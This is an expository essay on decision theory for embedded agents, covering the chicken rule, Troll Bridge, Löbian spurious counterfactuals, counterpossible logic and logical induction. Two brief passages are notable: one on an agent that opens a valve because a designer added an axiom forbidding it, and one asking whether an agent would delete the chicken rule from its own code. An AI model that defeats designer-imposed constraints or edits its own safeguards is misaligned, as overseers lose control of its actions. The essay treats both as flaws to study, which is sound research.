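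The implicit chicken rule works only when the agent assesses its own choice. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses the same search to advise a program that always takes the action Low. The actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program doesn't take Med, so it also proves that Med would yield 3, and if the search checks Med before High, it recommends Med. The search doesn't control the program, so recommending Med doesn't make the proved statement false. MUDT can thus choose well for itself without a correct general account of what would happen if a program acted differently.

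### What the repair costs

**Self-knowledge.** With an explicit chicken rule, the agent can never prove which action it will take. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge on purpose. The rule is also dangerous if the agent has a false premise about its own behaviour. Suppose a designer tries to keep the agent from opening a valve by adding the axiom "the agent does not open the valve". The agent can now prove this statement, so step 1 makes it open the valve immediately. Leaving out step 1 doesn't help MUDT here, because it proves that opening the valve leads to the best outcome on its list, and opens it unless it first finds such a proof for another action.

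Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether the agent would delete the chicken rule from its source code if it could. If PA is sound, the rule (step 1) never leads to an action, so a routine that removes instructions with no effect might delete it. The agent would then be vulnerable to spurious proofs again.

**Computation.** Slepnev's agent needs a halting oracle because step 1 has to establish that certain proofs do not exist. An agent without one can search only for proofs up to a certain length, but Slepnev objects that this limit is a "magic constant" that the designer cannot derive from the world's program. Step 1 would also need a higher limit than step 2, because a genuine proof and a spurious one combine into a proof, longer than either, that the agent does not take the action.

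MUDT avoids the oracle in worlds simple enough for provability logic. The agent's formula mentions the agent's action only inside □, because the agent has to reason about the world and cannot run it. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains that such a formula always has an equivalent without self-reference. For the agent that gets chocolate by saying no, the equivalent of *a* is □⊥, "PA is inconsistent", which is false. An ordinary program can find these equivalents and decide whether they are true. When the world can be any program, the problem is undecidable, and the agent again needs an oracle or a limit.

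**Probability.** The proof search can handle chance if the agent knows the odds. Slepnev's slides give the example of an absent-minded driver who must go straight on at the first of two identical crossroads and turn off at the second, but can't remember which one they have reached. The driver sees a coin flip at each crossroads. The agent treats the four possible pairs of flips as separate cases and looks for the strategy that provably gets the driver home in the most cases. Ignoring the coin never works. Going straight on after heads and turning off after tails works in one case out of four, when the first flip is heads and the second is tails.

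An agent that assigns probabilities to its own actions is harder to repair, because it cannot rate an action that has probability 0. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework that assigns probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a number above 0 but below every positive real number. A common substitute is to occasionally take each action at random, which *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes as the analogue of the chicken rule.

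*two issues with playing chicken with the universe* calls the chicken rule a hack that removes one contradiction without explaining what the counterfactual "if I took the $10" should mean. The post tries to show that the contradiction can return in another way. Its example is an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. From scans of the agent's brain, we prove that it will picture 5 and not 10. We also prove that if it takes the $10, it will first picture 10. Supposing that it takes the $10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. According to the post, the chicken rule does not apply because nobody has proved anything about the choice itself.

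This example does not work against Slepnev's agent. Together, the two facts about picturing numbers imply that the agent does not take the $10. If PA proved both facts, it would also prove that the agent does not take the $10, and step 1 would then make the agent take it. The example could work against an agent with a limited search, which might find the spurious payoff before it combines the two facts. The more general complaint is still correct, because the chicken rule ensures that PA never refutes "the agent takes the $10", but it doesn't ensure that what PA derives from that sentence is what would really happen.

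## Testing the repaired agent and looking for better counterfactuals

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that the chicken rule does not solve, and Abram Demski gave it its usual presentation under the name Troll Bridge. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll under the bridge can read the agent's source code, and it blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the first formal version, the troll's test is whether PA is inconsistent:

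- If the agent crosses and PA is consistent, it gets 10.
- If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, it gets −10.
- If the agent stays, it gets 0.

PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. A program with the single instruction "cross" would get 10.

### The proof that crossing means destruction

Now let MUDT face the bridge. It looks for a proof of the best outcome first, and we can suppose that it checks crossing before staying. Write C for "the agent crosses". PA can carry out this argument:

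1. Suppose that PA proves C → U = −10, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it finds a proof of C → U = 10 or of C → U = 0. It never looks for anything worse, because PA proves that staying pays 0.
3. So PA proves two different payoffs for crossing, and therefore proves that the agent does not cross.
4. A proof that the agent does not cross yields a proof of C → U = 10, which is the first thing the agent looks for. It finds that proof and crosses, and PA can prove this too.
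5. PA now proves both that the agent crosses and that it does not. PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
6. Without the suppositions, this gives □(C → U = −10) → (C → U = −10).
7. C → U = −10. This follows from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

Line 4 spells out a step that Demski's version covers only briefly. The agent finds no proof that crossing yields 10 or 0, since such a proof would mean PA is inconsistent. It does find the proof that staying yields 0, so it stays.

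The chicken rule was supposed to prevent this, and in a sense it works, because PA never refutes C and so has a model in which the agent crosses. But line 7 implies that C holds only if PA is inconsistent. Conversely, if PA were inconsistent, it would prove C → U = 10 and the agent would cross, so C is equivalent to □⊥. PA cannot refute □⊥, by Gödel's second theorem, so it has models in which □⊥ is true, although □⊥ is false of the ordinary whole numbers. These models contain extra "numbers", one of which meets PA's definition of a code for a proof of 2 = 1. The agent rates crossing by what happens in these models, and the bridge explodes in all of them.

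Demski objects to how this agent evaluates the conditional about crossing, but does not blame it for staying. The agent acts only on proofs, and it cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. It should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain of disaster, and it reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

A commenter pointed out that the argument depends on details of the agent's program, such as what it does when its searches fail. Demski replied that one can adapt the troll to a different program, and that an agent whose sensible behaviour depends on its default action is worrying anyway.

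### An agent that can weigh the risk

An agent with probabilities ought to do better, because it can accept a small chance of disaster. Suppose it gives probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes, and follows these rules:

1. If P(C) = 0, cross.
2. If P(C) = 1, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

The first two rules are a chicken rule for probabilities. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of rule 1.

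Suppose again that PA proves C → U = −10 and that the agent crosses. Its expected utility for crossing would be −10, so rule 3 cannot be why it crossed. It must have crossed because of rule 1, so the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if PA proves C → U = −10, that sentence is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. The agent then assigns crossing an expected utility of −10 and does not cross.

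The agent refuses to cross even if an explosion would lose it only 0.000001 points. With that penalty, an agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure that the bridge would explode. The argument works as long as an explosion is even slightly worse than staying. It concludes that an explosion is certain if the agent crosses, so the 10 points for a safe crossing get no weight.

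An agent that rates its actions by conditional probabilities in this way follows evidential decision theory (EDT). Demski considers proof-based agents closely related to EDT agents. Both kinds of agent add "I take this action" to what they know and work out what follows, as if they had observed themselves taking the action.

### From the chicken rule to random exploration

It seems that the agent could simply try the bridge now and then and learn that it is safe. But random exploration is an analogue of the chicken rule, and Demski connects the two by a chain of rules in which each resembles the next:

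- Take any action that you prove you will not take.
- Take any action to which you give probability 0.
- Take any action to which you give a probability below some small number ε.
- Take each action at random with probability ε.

The first two rules coincide if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly the sentences it can refute. Raising the threshold to ε makes sense because an agent has little experience of what happens after actions it very rarely takes. The last rule uses an outside source of randomness, while the rule before it uses the agent's own probabilities. The chicken rule gives the agent models in which it takes each action, while exploration gives it experience of taking them.

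An agent that explores sometimes crosses at random, rather than because crossing is a good idea. The matching troll therefore blows up the bridge when the agent crosses while exploring, as well as when PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent explores in 2% of rounds, and in those rounds flips a coin to decide whether to cross. In 1,000 rounds it crosses about ten times while exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge each time.

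The logical argument also still applies. If PA proved that crossing has a payoff of −10 in a given round, the agent would cross in that round only if it was exploring or its logic was inconsistent, and the bridge would explode in either case. The agent therefore concludes by Löb's theorem that crossing is bad in every round, including rounds when it is not exploring.

Demski does not argue for every version in equal detail:

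| Version | What Demski provides |
|---|---|
| Proof-based agent | Proof |
| Probabilities that respect all of logic | Proof |
| The same, with repeated rounds and exploration | Informal proof |
| The agent crosses when the utilities are equal, and the troll punishes that too | Assertion that the same proof works |
| Beliefs that respect only the proofs found so far | Assertion |
| A logical inductor that explores | Assertion, with the proof omitted |

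The assertion about equal utilities is easy to check, since a rating of −10 cannot equal one of 0. The other two assertions matter more because they extend the problem to agents that are not logically omniscient. Demski expects the logical inductor agent to cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each round, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. That would be a striking failure, but without the details it is weaker evidence than the omniscient cases.

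A machine that learns only by trial and error, without logic, can also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration, but only if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is too low. If that estimate is high enough, the machine crosses every time and its experience confirms the estimate. In the original Troll Bridge problem, no initial estimate helps the agent cross.

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* isolates a further weakness of exploration. The agent in that environment gets an observation from which it can work out whether it is about to explore. If it uses the observation, some of its actions again have probability 0, so it cannot condition on them. Ignoring the observation avoids this problem, but the agent then loses whatever else it could have learned from it.

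A commenter there called exploration a hack and thought that an agent's natural uncertainty before it has finished thinking should be enough. Another asked why, then, nearly all programs that choose among slot machines explore. The reply was that early pulls provide information for later ones, which doesn't help an agent that chooses only once. Forced exploration can be a terrible policy even over many rounds, because such an agent would eventually press a button that destroys the world, as Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021).

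### Whether refusing is a mistake

Some readers think the agent's reasoning is sane. In one commenter's rough summary, an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so has proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so the bridge explodes. This is correct for the proof-based agent. An observer who knows its program and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion.

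Demski objects that an agent's reasoning about an action should not include the step "I must be mad". Suppose a chess player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player finds nothing wrong with the move but rejects it, reasoning that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so the sacrifice would fail.

The commenter defended the chess player, arguing that someone whose skill varies from day to day, and whose last few moves were bad, should avoid lines that demand precise play. Demski conceded this, because the earlier moves are independent evidence of a bad day. The reasoning remains objectionable when it is circular, with the move looking bad only because the player expects to blunder after it, and the player expecting to blunder only because the move looks bad.

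Demski also conceded that the proof-based agent's refusal to cross might be sane. It has an independent reason to stay, since it never takes risks and cannot prove that crossing is safe. The probabilistic agent could cross as a calculated risk, and the only reason to think crossing foolish is the Löbian argument. This distinction seems right, because an agent can sensibly decline to rely on its own consistency, but that does not justify certainty that the bridge would explode.

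Two quick fixes have been popular with readers. In the first, the agent reflects that it is usually reasonable, crosses, and thinks no further. Demski replies that the agent would need a reason to stop thinking, and if that reason is that it foresees the Löbian proof, then foreseeing it is already enough to keep the agent from crossing. The second fix is to treat proofs as slightly less than certain, say 99.9%. This can block the argument, but the agent could then improve its beliefs by trusting proofs more, which would make its decisions worse. Demski wants an agent that fully respects logic and still crosses.

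Another commenter thought the agent's conditional was right for an observer but wrong for an agent that is still deciding. Whether PA is consistent helps determine what the agent does, but what the agent does doesn't help determine whether PA is consistent. So when the agent imagines crossing, it should hold the consistency of PA fixed.

### Cutting links in a graph

In Judea Pearl's method for causal graphs, the designer draws the world as a network, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and represents the agent's action by one node. To find out what would happen if the agent took an action, the designer cuts the arrows into that node, sets the node to the action, and works out the effects downstream. Causal decision theory evaluates actions this way.

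Soares and Fallenstein use a second blackmail story to show what the cut achieves. A trading program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict what the program will do. The researcher asks for $100 million in only two cases, when there is no scandal and the program would pay, and when there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The message explains all this. If the program pays, it can infer that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. But paying does not prevent scandals. A program that pays loses about $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million. In the graph, no arrow leads from the payment to the scandal, so causal decision theory recommends refusing.

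On Troll Bridge, the cut removes the step from "the agent crosses" back to "its proof search must have succeeded", so supposing that the agent crosses doesn't change whether PA is consistent. An agent that is 99% confident that PA is consistent values crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and crosses.

However, the method does not specify how to draw the graph. In an accurate description of the world, the action is the work of many transistors rather than a single node. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that may overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. A graph that omits the transistors also omits that difference. Causal decision theory also treats an exact copy's choice as fixed, as it does the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

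*Functional decision theory* also makes a cut, but in a different place. The agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure, treated as an abstract object like a program, had a different output. Every copy's output and every accurate prediction would then change too. Soares and Fallenstein apply this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Against a copy that cooperates with fixed probability p, an agent using causal decision theory expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. An agent that considers changing the output of the shared program instead expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

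This needs a graph with logical links as well as causal ones. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that it is unclear how to encode logical links or how a change should spread along them. In Troll Bridge, for example, PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. If the designer draws an arrow from the agent's output to the consistency of PA, the bridge blows up in the crossings the agent imagines. If the arrow points the other way, cutting the arrows into the output removes it, and the agent crosses. The equivalence has no direction, so the designer must get the arrow's direction from somewhere else.

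Two recent proposals also take these links as inputs. Game theory usually assumes that other players' policies stay the same when one player's changes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) replaces this assumption with an explicit account of how the policies may depend on one another. Mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can then be an equilibrium, meaning that each policy is a best response. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) expresses decision problems as structural equations, the mathematics behind causal graphs. In its "personal decision theory", an agent maximises its own counterfactual utility as estimated by its subjective model. Sjölander shows that, under certain assumptions, this is the best theory to impose on a whole population. An agent following it would cross the bridge if crossing ranked above staying in its model,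 but Troll Bridge puts that ranking in dispute.

### Ranking consequences by proof length

Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if PA has a much shorter proof of φ → ψ than of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ. The idea is that a proof of a genuine consequence follows the world's program directly, while a spurious proof is longer because it also goes through the agent's program. Garrabrant kept the conjecture informal because "genuine counterfactual consequence" has no definition, although some cases are clear. In Newcomb's problem, for example, box 2 would be empty if the agent took both boxes.

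Participants at the workshop where he proposed it could not at first find a good counterexample, and nicknamed it the Trolljecture. Eisenstat then found one, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a simplified version. In that version, action 2 gives a utility of 5, and action 1 gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

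This is Troll Bridge with different numbers, and PA proves the wrong conditional, A = 1 → U = 0:

1. Suppose that A = 1 and U is not 0. Then PA is consistent, because action 1 would otherwise pay 0.
2. Since the agent took action 1, its search succeeded, so PA proves A = 1 → U = 10.
3. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves A = 1, and therefore U = 10.
4. Action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is then inconsistent, which contradicts line 1.

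PA does not prove that A = 1 leads to any other payoff, so the conjecture assigns A = 1 a payoff of 0. We would expect 10, since PA is in fact consistent. The post traces the error to line 2, which it calls "causally backwards" because the inference there runs from the action to the search that caused it.

Limiting the agent's search to proofs of length at most n makes the failure clearer. PA then proves both conditionals. The length of the wrong one's proof grows only about as fast as the number of digits in n. Any proof of the right one must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1.

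*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to fix the idea by adding what we believe to the premises. From "PA is consistent" and "A = 1", the proof that U = 10 is very short, because it only requires reading the world's program. The proof that U = 0 is longer because it needs Gödel's second theorem. The proposal gives a sentence a value near 1 if its proof from the premises is much shorter than that of its negation, so it correctly favours 10. The same ranking would favour crossing the bridge. Contradictory premises cause no problem as long as the contradiction is hard to reach, just as a mathematician can reason about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. But according to an update to the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

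*Counterfactual Induction* turns proof length into prices for a betting market. A sentence has a low value in an imagined world if a short proof from the assumptions that define that world refutes it. The post argues against using conditional probabilities instead because they become unreliable for very unlikely events, and because people seem to imagine the unlikely event directly, without dividing one probability by another.

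The resulting values are not always probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen, and every statement of the form "one of these three will happen" has the value 1/2. The four such statements total 2, but under any probability distribution they would total 3, because each event appears in three of them. A market whose prices had to be probabilities could be exploited, so the post allows a looser kind of value. It lists five conditions for these values, but its author could not show that all five are compatible. If "the agent crosses" is the only assumption, the short Löbian proof quickly refutes a safe crossing, so this method seems to repeat the mistake on Troll Bridge.

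### Impossible worlds

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible first half a counterpossible, and Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents embedded in their environments need to reason with them. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, start from two standard examples about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible:

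- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.
- If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised.

On the usual accounts, by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, both conditionals are true because no possible world makes the first half true. Timothy Williamson defends this result because it allows a stronger logic. But it would also make every claim about the payoff of an action true whenever the agent will not take that action, which is the 5-and-10 problem again.

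Huang and Wen divide worlds into three layers: possible worlds, worlds that obey classical logic but violate a necessary truth (such as one where gold has atomic number 50), and worlds where even logic can fail. A selection function picks the worlds to consider for each supposition, and "if φ were so, ψ would be" is true when ψ holds in all of them. If the supposition is logically possible, the function never picks a world where logic fails. One can therefore suppose that gold has atomic number 50 and still use classical logic to reason about whether it would be a metal. A stronger version of the system requires the function to pick at least one world, so that no counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible supposition) is true just because there are no worlds to check. Huang and Wen prove that both versions are decidable.

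This can block the Troll Bridge argument. If the truths of arithmetic are necessary, "this program crosses" is impossible for a program that stays, and the logic does not require the selected worlds to satisfy PA's theorem that crossing implies destruction. It does not require the bridge to be intact in those worlds either. The selection function is part of each model, and the axioms allow both outcomes. An agent can therefore use the logic to reason with counterfactuals it already has, but not to determine which ones to believe about its own actions.

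Jessica Taylor proposes avoiding impossible suppositions. The agent treats its choice as evidence about which source code it has, so it imagines having a program that crosses rather than its actual program giving a different output. This approach is coherent, but it uses a conditional rather than a counterfactual. It probably also needs a chicken rule, which would make the agent vulnerable to the troll.

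### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that the search for a correct procedure for evaluating counterfactuals was misguided. Probability theory requires a person's beliefs about the weather to be consistent with each other, but it does not determine what those beliefs should be. Perhaps a theory of counterfactuals should likewise impose only a few rules of coherence and leave most counterfactuals to the agent.

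In the most permissive version, C(A|B) is a basic sentence meaning "if B were so, A would be", with one axiom:

> C(A|B) and B → A

If the agent does B, its counterfactual about B has to match what happens. The agent takes whichever action its counterfactuals rate highest, without a chicken rule or forced exploration. On Troll Bridge, such an agent can rate crossing at 10 even if PA proves C → U = −10. Such a proof would no longer imply that an agent that crosses does so for a dumb reason, so the Löbian argument fails.

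Demski nevertheless rejects this version, arguing that one can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, like the bets Carol accepted. Demski's argument favours EDT, but EDT fails on Troll Bridge.

Demski proposes that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in the real world but need not agree in every hypothetical one. Suppose both are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If PA proved C → U = −10, as the Löbian argument assumes, the conditional expectation for crossing would drop to −10, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looks good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. A proof of C → U = −10 would therefore not make that statement true, so Löb's theorem does not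 apply and PA has no such proof. In the real world, then, the conditional expectation stays at 10, leaving no difference for bets to exploit.

A troll could punish agents for any difference between the two expectations. Demski considers that unfair, because it would punish everyone who doesn't follow EDT, and followers of EDT never cross. No agent could then cross safely, so refusing to cross would no longer seem like a mistake.

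This is the most promising of the proposals, but Demski had not built an agent that works this way. The example assumes that the two expectations agree. A commenter objected that an unshakeable belief that crossing yields 10 is not a theory, and that the agent needs some way to revise its counterfactuals when they turn out badly.

Learning them is hard because, as *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* stresses, an agent never observes the results of actions it does not take. Demski illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, using $1 and $10 in place of $1,000 and $1,000,000. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only box 2. Two hypotheses compete:

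| Hypothesis | Taking one box pays | Taking both pays |
|---|---|---|
| The choice does not affect the contents | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| The contents follow the choice | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the agent mostly believes the first hypothesis, takes one box anyway, and finds $10. It now knows that it took one box, so p = 1. The first hypothesis then implies that taking both would have paid $11, and nothing ever contradicts this. Anyone who bet that taking both would have paid $1 has probably lost the money for good, although the second hypothesis correctly predicts the payoff of every choice the agent actually makes.

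Demski considers making these bets refundable if the agent does not take the action in question. The second hypothesis could then win money from the first. But if the agent constructs refundable bets from ordinary probabilities, a proof of C → U = −10 makes a bet on a safe crossing worthless, and the Troll Bridge problem returns. The value of the bets would have to depend on experience but not on such proofs, which means giving up the usual definition of conditional probability.

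## Replacing certainty about logic with probabilities

The repairs so far change how the agent compares its actions but leave it certain of everything it can prove. Another view is that this certainty is the fault. An agent that is still deliberating has not yet computed its choice, so it should be unsure of that choice, as it is of any other unfinished calculation. It would then give every action a probability above 0 and could consider what to expect from each.

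Ordinary probability theory has no room for doubt about logical facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we do not. The input may have come from a coin toss we did not see, in which case only an observation will help. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, in which case we can find the answer by thinking for long enough. In probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

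The usual betting argument for coherent probabilities requires the same omniscience. Carol lost money because her probabilities did not add up, but a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also win for certain against anyone who gives φ a probability of 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask only that no *efficient* betting strategy be able to win without limit.

### Prices and traders

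Each day, a logical inductor assigns every sentence a price between $0 and $1. The price represents a probability, because a share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A separate deductive process outputs theorems. On day n, it might output every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The inductor has to assign sensible prices to sentences before their proofs appear.

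Imaginary traders test the prices. A trader is a program that produces a daily strategy for buying and selling shares at that day's prices. It must produce the strategy for day n in polynomial time, so its running time may grow like n² or n¹⁰ but not like 2ⁿ. The amounts it trades must also change continuously with the prices.

A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses. To test for this, we value its holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 20, the trader has risked about $10 by then, and it gains 50 cents a day forever after. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

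Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, and each share pays $1 if its sentence is true. A trader spends $5 on 10 shares in φ at 20 cents and 10 in ψ at 30 cents. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, at least one of the two is true in every truth assignment consistent with the theorems so far, so the holdings are worth at least $10. The criterion therefore makes prices consistent with one another even for sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. In the limit, they form a probability distribution that assigns 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence PA refutes.

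*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a related test for language models. It treats a model's confidence in each sentence as a price and measures the profit that a restricted class of traders can guarantee. Suppose a model gives a sentence 70% and its paraphrase 60%. A trader who sells half a share in the first and buys half a share in the second gains 5 cents whether or not the sentences are true. The test covers a finite set of sentences whose logical relations the tester already knows, which is a much easier setting than arithmetic.

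### How the algorithm sets the prices

Each day's prices have to allow for trades that themselves depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an ordinary program can still compute prices that satisfy the criterion. It works in four steps:

1. List every efficient trader. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs each program with each polynomial and cuts the program off when it exceeds that limit.
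2. Give each trader a budget of b dollars, for every whole number b, and scale down any trade that could take its losses past b.
3. Add up all the trades, with a weight of 2^(−k−b) for trader k with budget b. The weights shrink so fast that the losing traders cost this combined trader at most $2, so if any single trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too.
4. Choose prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

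The last step uses a fixed point of a rule for adjusting prices. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares in sentences priced at $1 and sells only shares in sentences priced at $0, so it cannot profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

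Suppose that at price q one trader buys 0.9 − q shares and another buys 0.3 − q shares, where a negative number means selling. The adjustment moves the price from q to q + (0.9 − q) + (0.3 − q) = 1.2 − q. The price stays unchanged only at q = 0.6, where the first trader buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3.

The program approximates the fixed point by trying fractions one after another until the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Its gains over all days total at most $1, so the combined trader does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

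### A remote digit of π

The sentences "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7", one for each day n, are quick to write down, but the known ways of calculating the digit soon take far too long. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the day's sentence converges on 10 cents if no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out in advance a subset of these sentences with a share of true sentences other than one in ten.

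To see why, suppose the price kept dropping to 7 cents. A trader could buy one share at that price, wait until its digit is known, and then buy another the next time the price dropped. About 10 of every 100 shares would pay $1, so the trader would spend $7 and get back about $10. It would have to wait for each digit to limit its risk, and the waits would be long, but its profit would still grow without limit. A trader that sells would profit in the same way if the price kept rising to 13 cents.

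The 10-cent price is temporary, because a sentence's price goes to $0 or $1 when the deductive process reaches the digit it describes. The theorem covers only the long run, so it does not guarantee that the price on day 100 is near 10 cents.

When claims follow a pattern, the market can learn to price them accurately before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. PA cannot prove this in general, but it can prove it for each input, because a proof can trace the program's run on that input. The market learns to price "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day n, although the proof may come millions of days later. Its separate prices for 0, 1 and 2 also come to add up to about $1.

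Similarly, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the market's day-n price for the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1 as n grows. The price of "PA is consistent" settles strictly between $0 and $1, because PA proves neither that sentence nor its negation. A reasoner that uses these prices as probabilities can therefore have some confidence in PA's consistency, whereas a proof-based agent can only fail to prove or disprove it.

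*Math for AI safety* suggests using logical inductors when agents read each other's code. An agent that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates will either find one within its time limit or not. With a logical inductor, it could assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation and revise it as the proof search continues.

### A sentence about its own probability

The knower paradox came from a sentence that amounts to "the agent does not know this". The diagonal lemma also gives sentences about probabilities. Write Pₙ(φ) for the price of φ on day n. For any fraction p between 0 and 1 there is a sentence χₙ for which PA proves

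> χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < p

Suppose p is 0.8. If the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents, χₙ is true and worth $1, so the market has priced it too low. If the price is 80 cents or more, χₙ is false and worth nothing. An agent that had to be certain that χₙ was true or certain that it was false would contradict itself.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to p. Suppose p is 80%. If the market predictably priced these sentences at 75 cents, they would be true, and traders would buy them and collect $1 each time. If it predictably priced them at 85 cents, they would be false, and traders would sell. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below. The sentences are also true about 80% of the time, in the sense that the running frequency of true sentences keeps returning to that figure. Otherwise a trader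 could profit from the difference.

This depends on the rule that trades must vary continuously with price. A trader that bought one share at any price below 80 cents and sold one share at 80 cents or above would leave the market with no stable price. A continuous trader that buys at 75 cents and sells at 85 must make no trade at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate self-reference by imagining a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10am tomorrow you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you grow confident in the claim, it becomes false, and if you grow doubtful, it becomes true, so your probability hovers around 80%.

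The market also assigns nearly accurate probabilities to statements about its other prices. If a price clearly lies between two bounds, the market comes to assign a probability near 1 to the statement that it does, and if the price clearly lies outside them, a probability near 0. These are approximate forms of positive and negative introspection. Bolander proved that the exact forms are inconsistent for an agent that also has Closure, Consistency and basic arithmetic, and giving up exactness seems a small loss if it avoids the paradox. A further theorem extends the result to the market's trust in its own later prices.

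### The obvious way to choose an action

Logical induction is a theory of belief. Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm does not make decisions, even about which sentences to reason about next. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes problems with the obvious way to get decisions from it, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it.

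The first obstacle is that the 5-and-10 problem recurs. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and bets that the agent gets $5 if it takes the $5 note and nothing if it takes the $10 note. No other trader has enough money to shift the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The trader wins its bet about the $5 and loses nothing on its bet about the $10.

The second bet is conditional, and placing it costs nothing. Let q be the market's probability that the agent gets $10, given that it takes the $10 note. The trader sells one share in "the agent takes the $10 note and gets $10" and buys q shares in "the agent takes the $10 note". By the definition of conditional probability, the sale brings in exactly what the purchase costs. When the agent takes the $5, both sentences are false, so the trader neither wins nor loses, and it makes the same bet in the next round.

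This is a spurious counterfactual like the earlier ones, but it depends on a trader's money instead of a proof. The example shows only that some logical inductors fail. Replying to comments on the post, Sam Eisenstat defended this kind of worst-case reasoning, arguing that the market's detailed behaviour is hard to analyse.

In the same comments, Slepnev pointed out that agents with a halting oracle can avoid the problem even without an explicit chicken rule, so the approximation may be at fault. Eisenstat agreed that ideas from provability could fix the two-note case, for example by giving probability 1 to everything already proved. But the logical inductor was meant to handle decisions where the agent cannot prove the consequences of its actions in time. Another commenter proposed adding traders rich enough to keep every action's probability above some minimum while the agent deliberates.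 Eisenstat answered that this does not make the first trader lose anything, because its bets about the $10 stay void unless the agent takes the $10.

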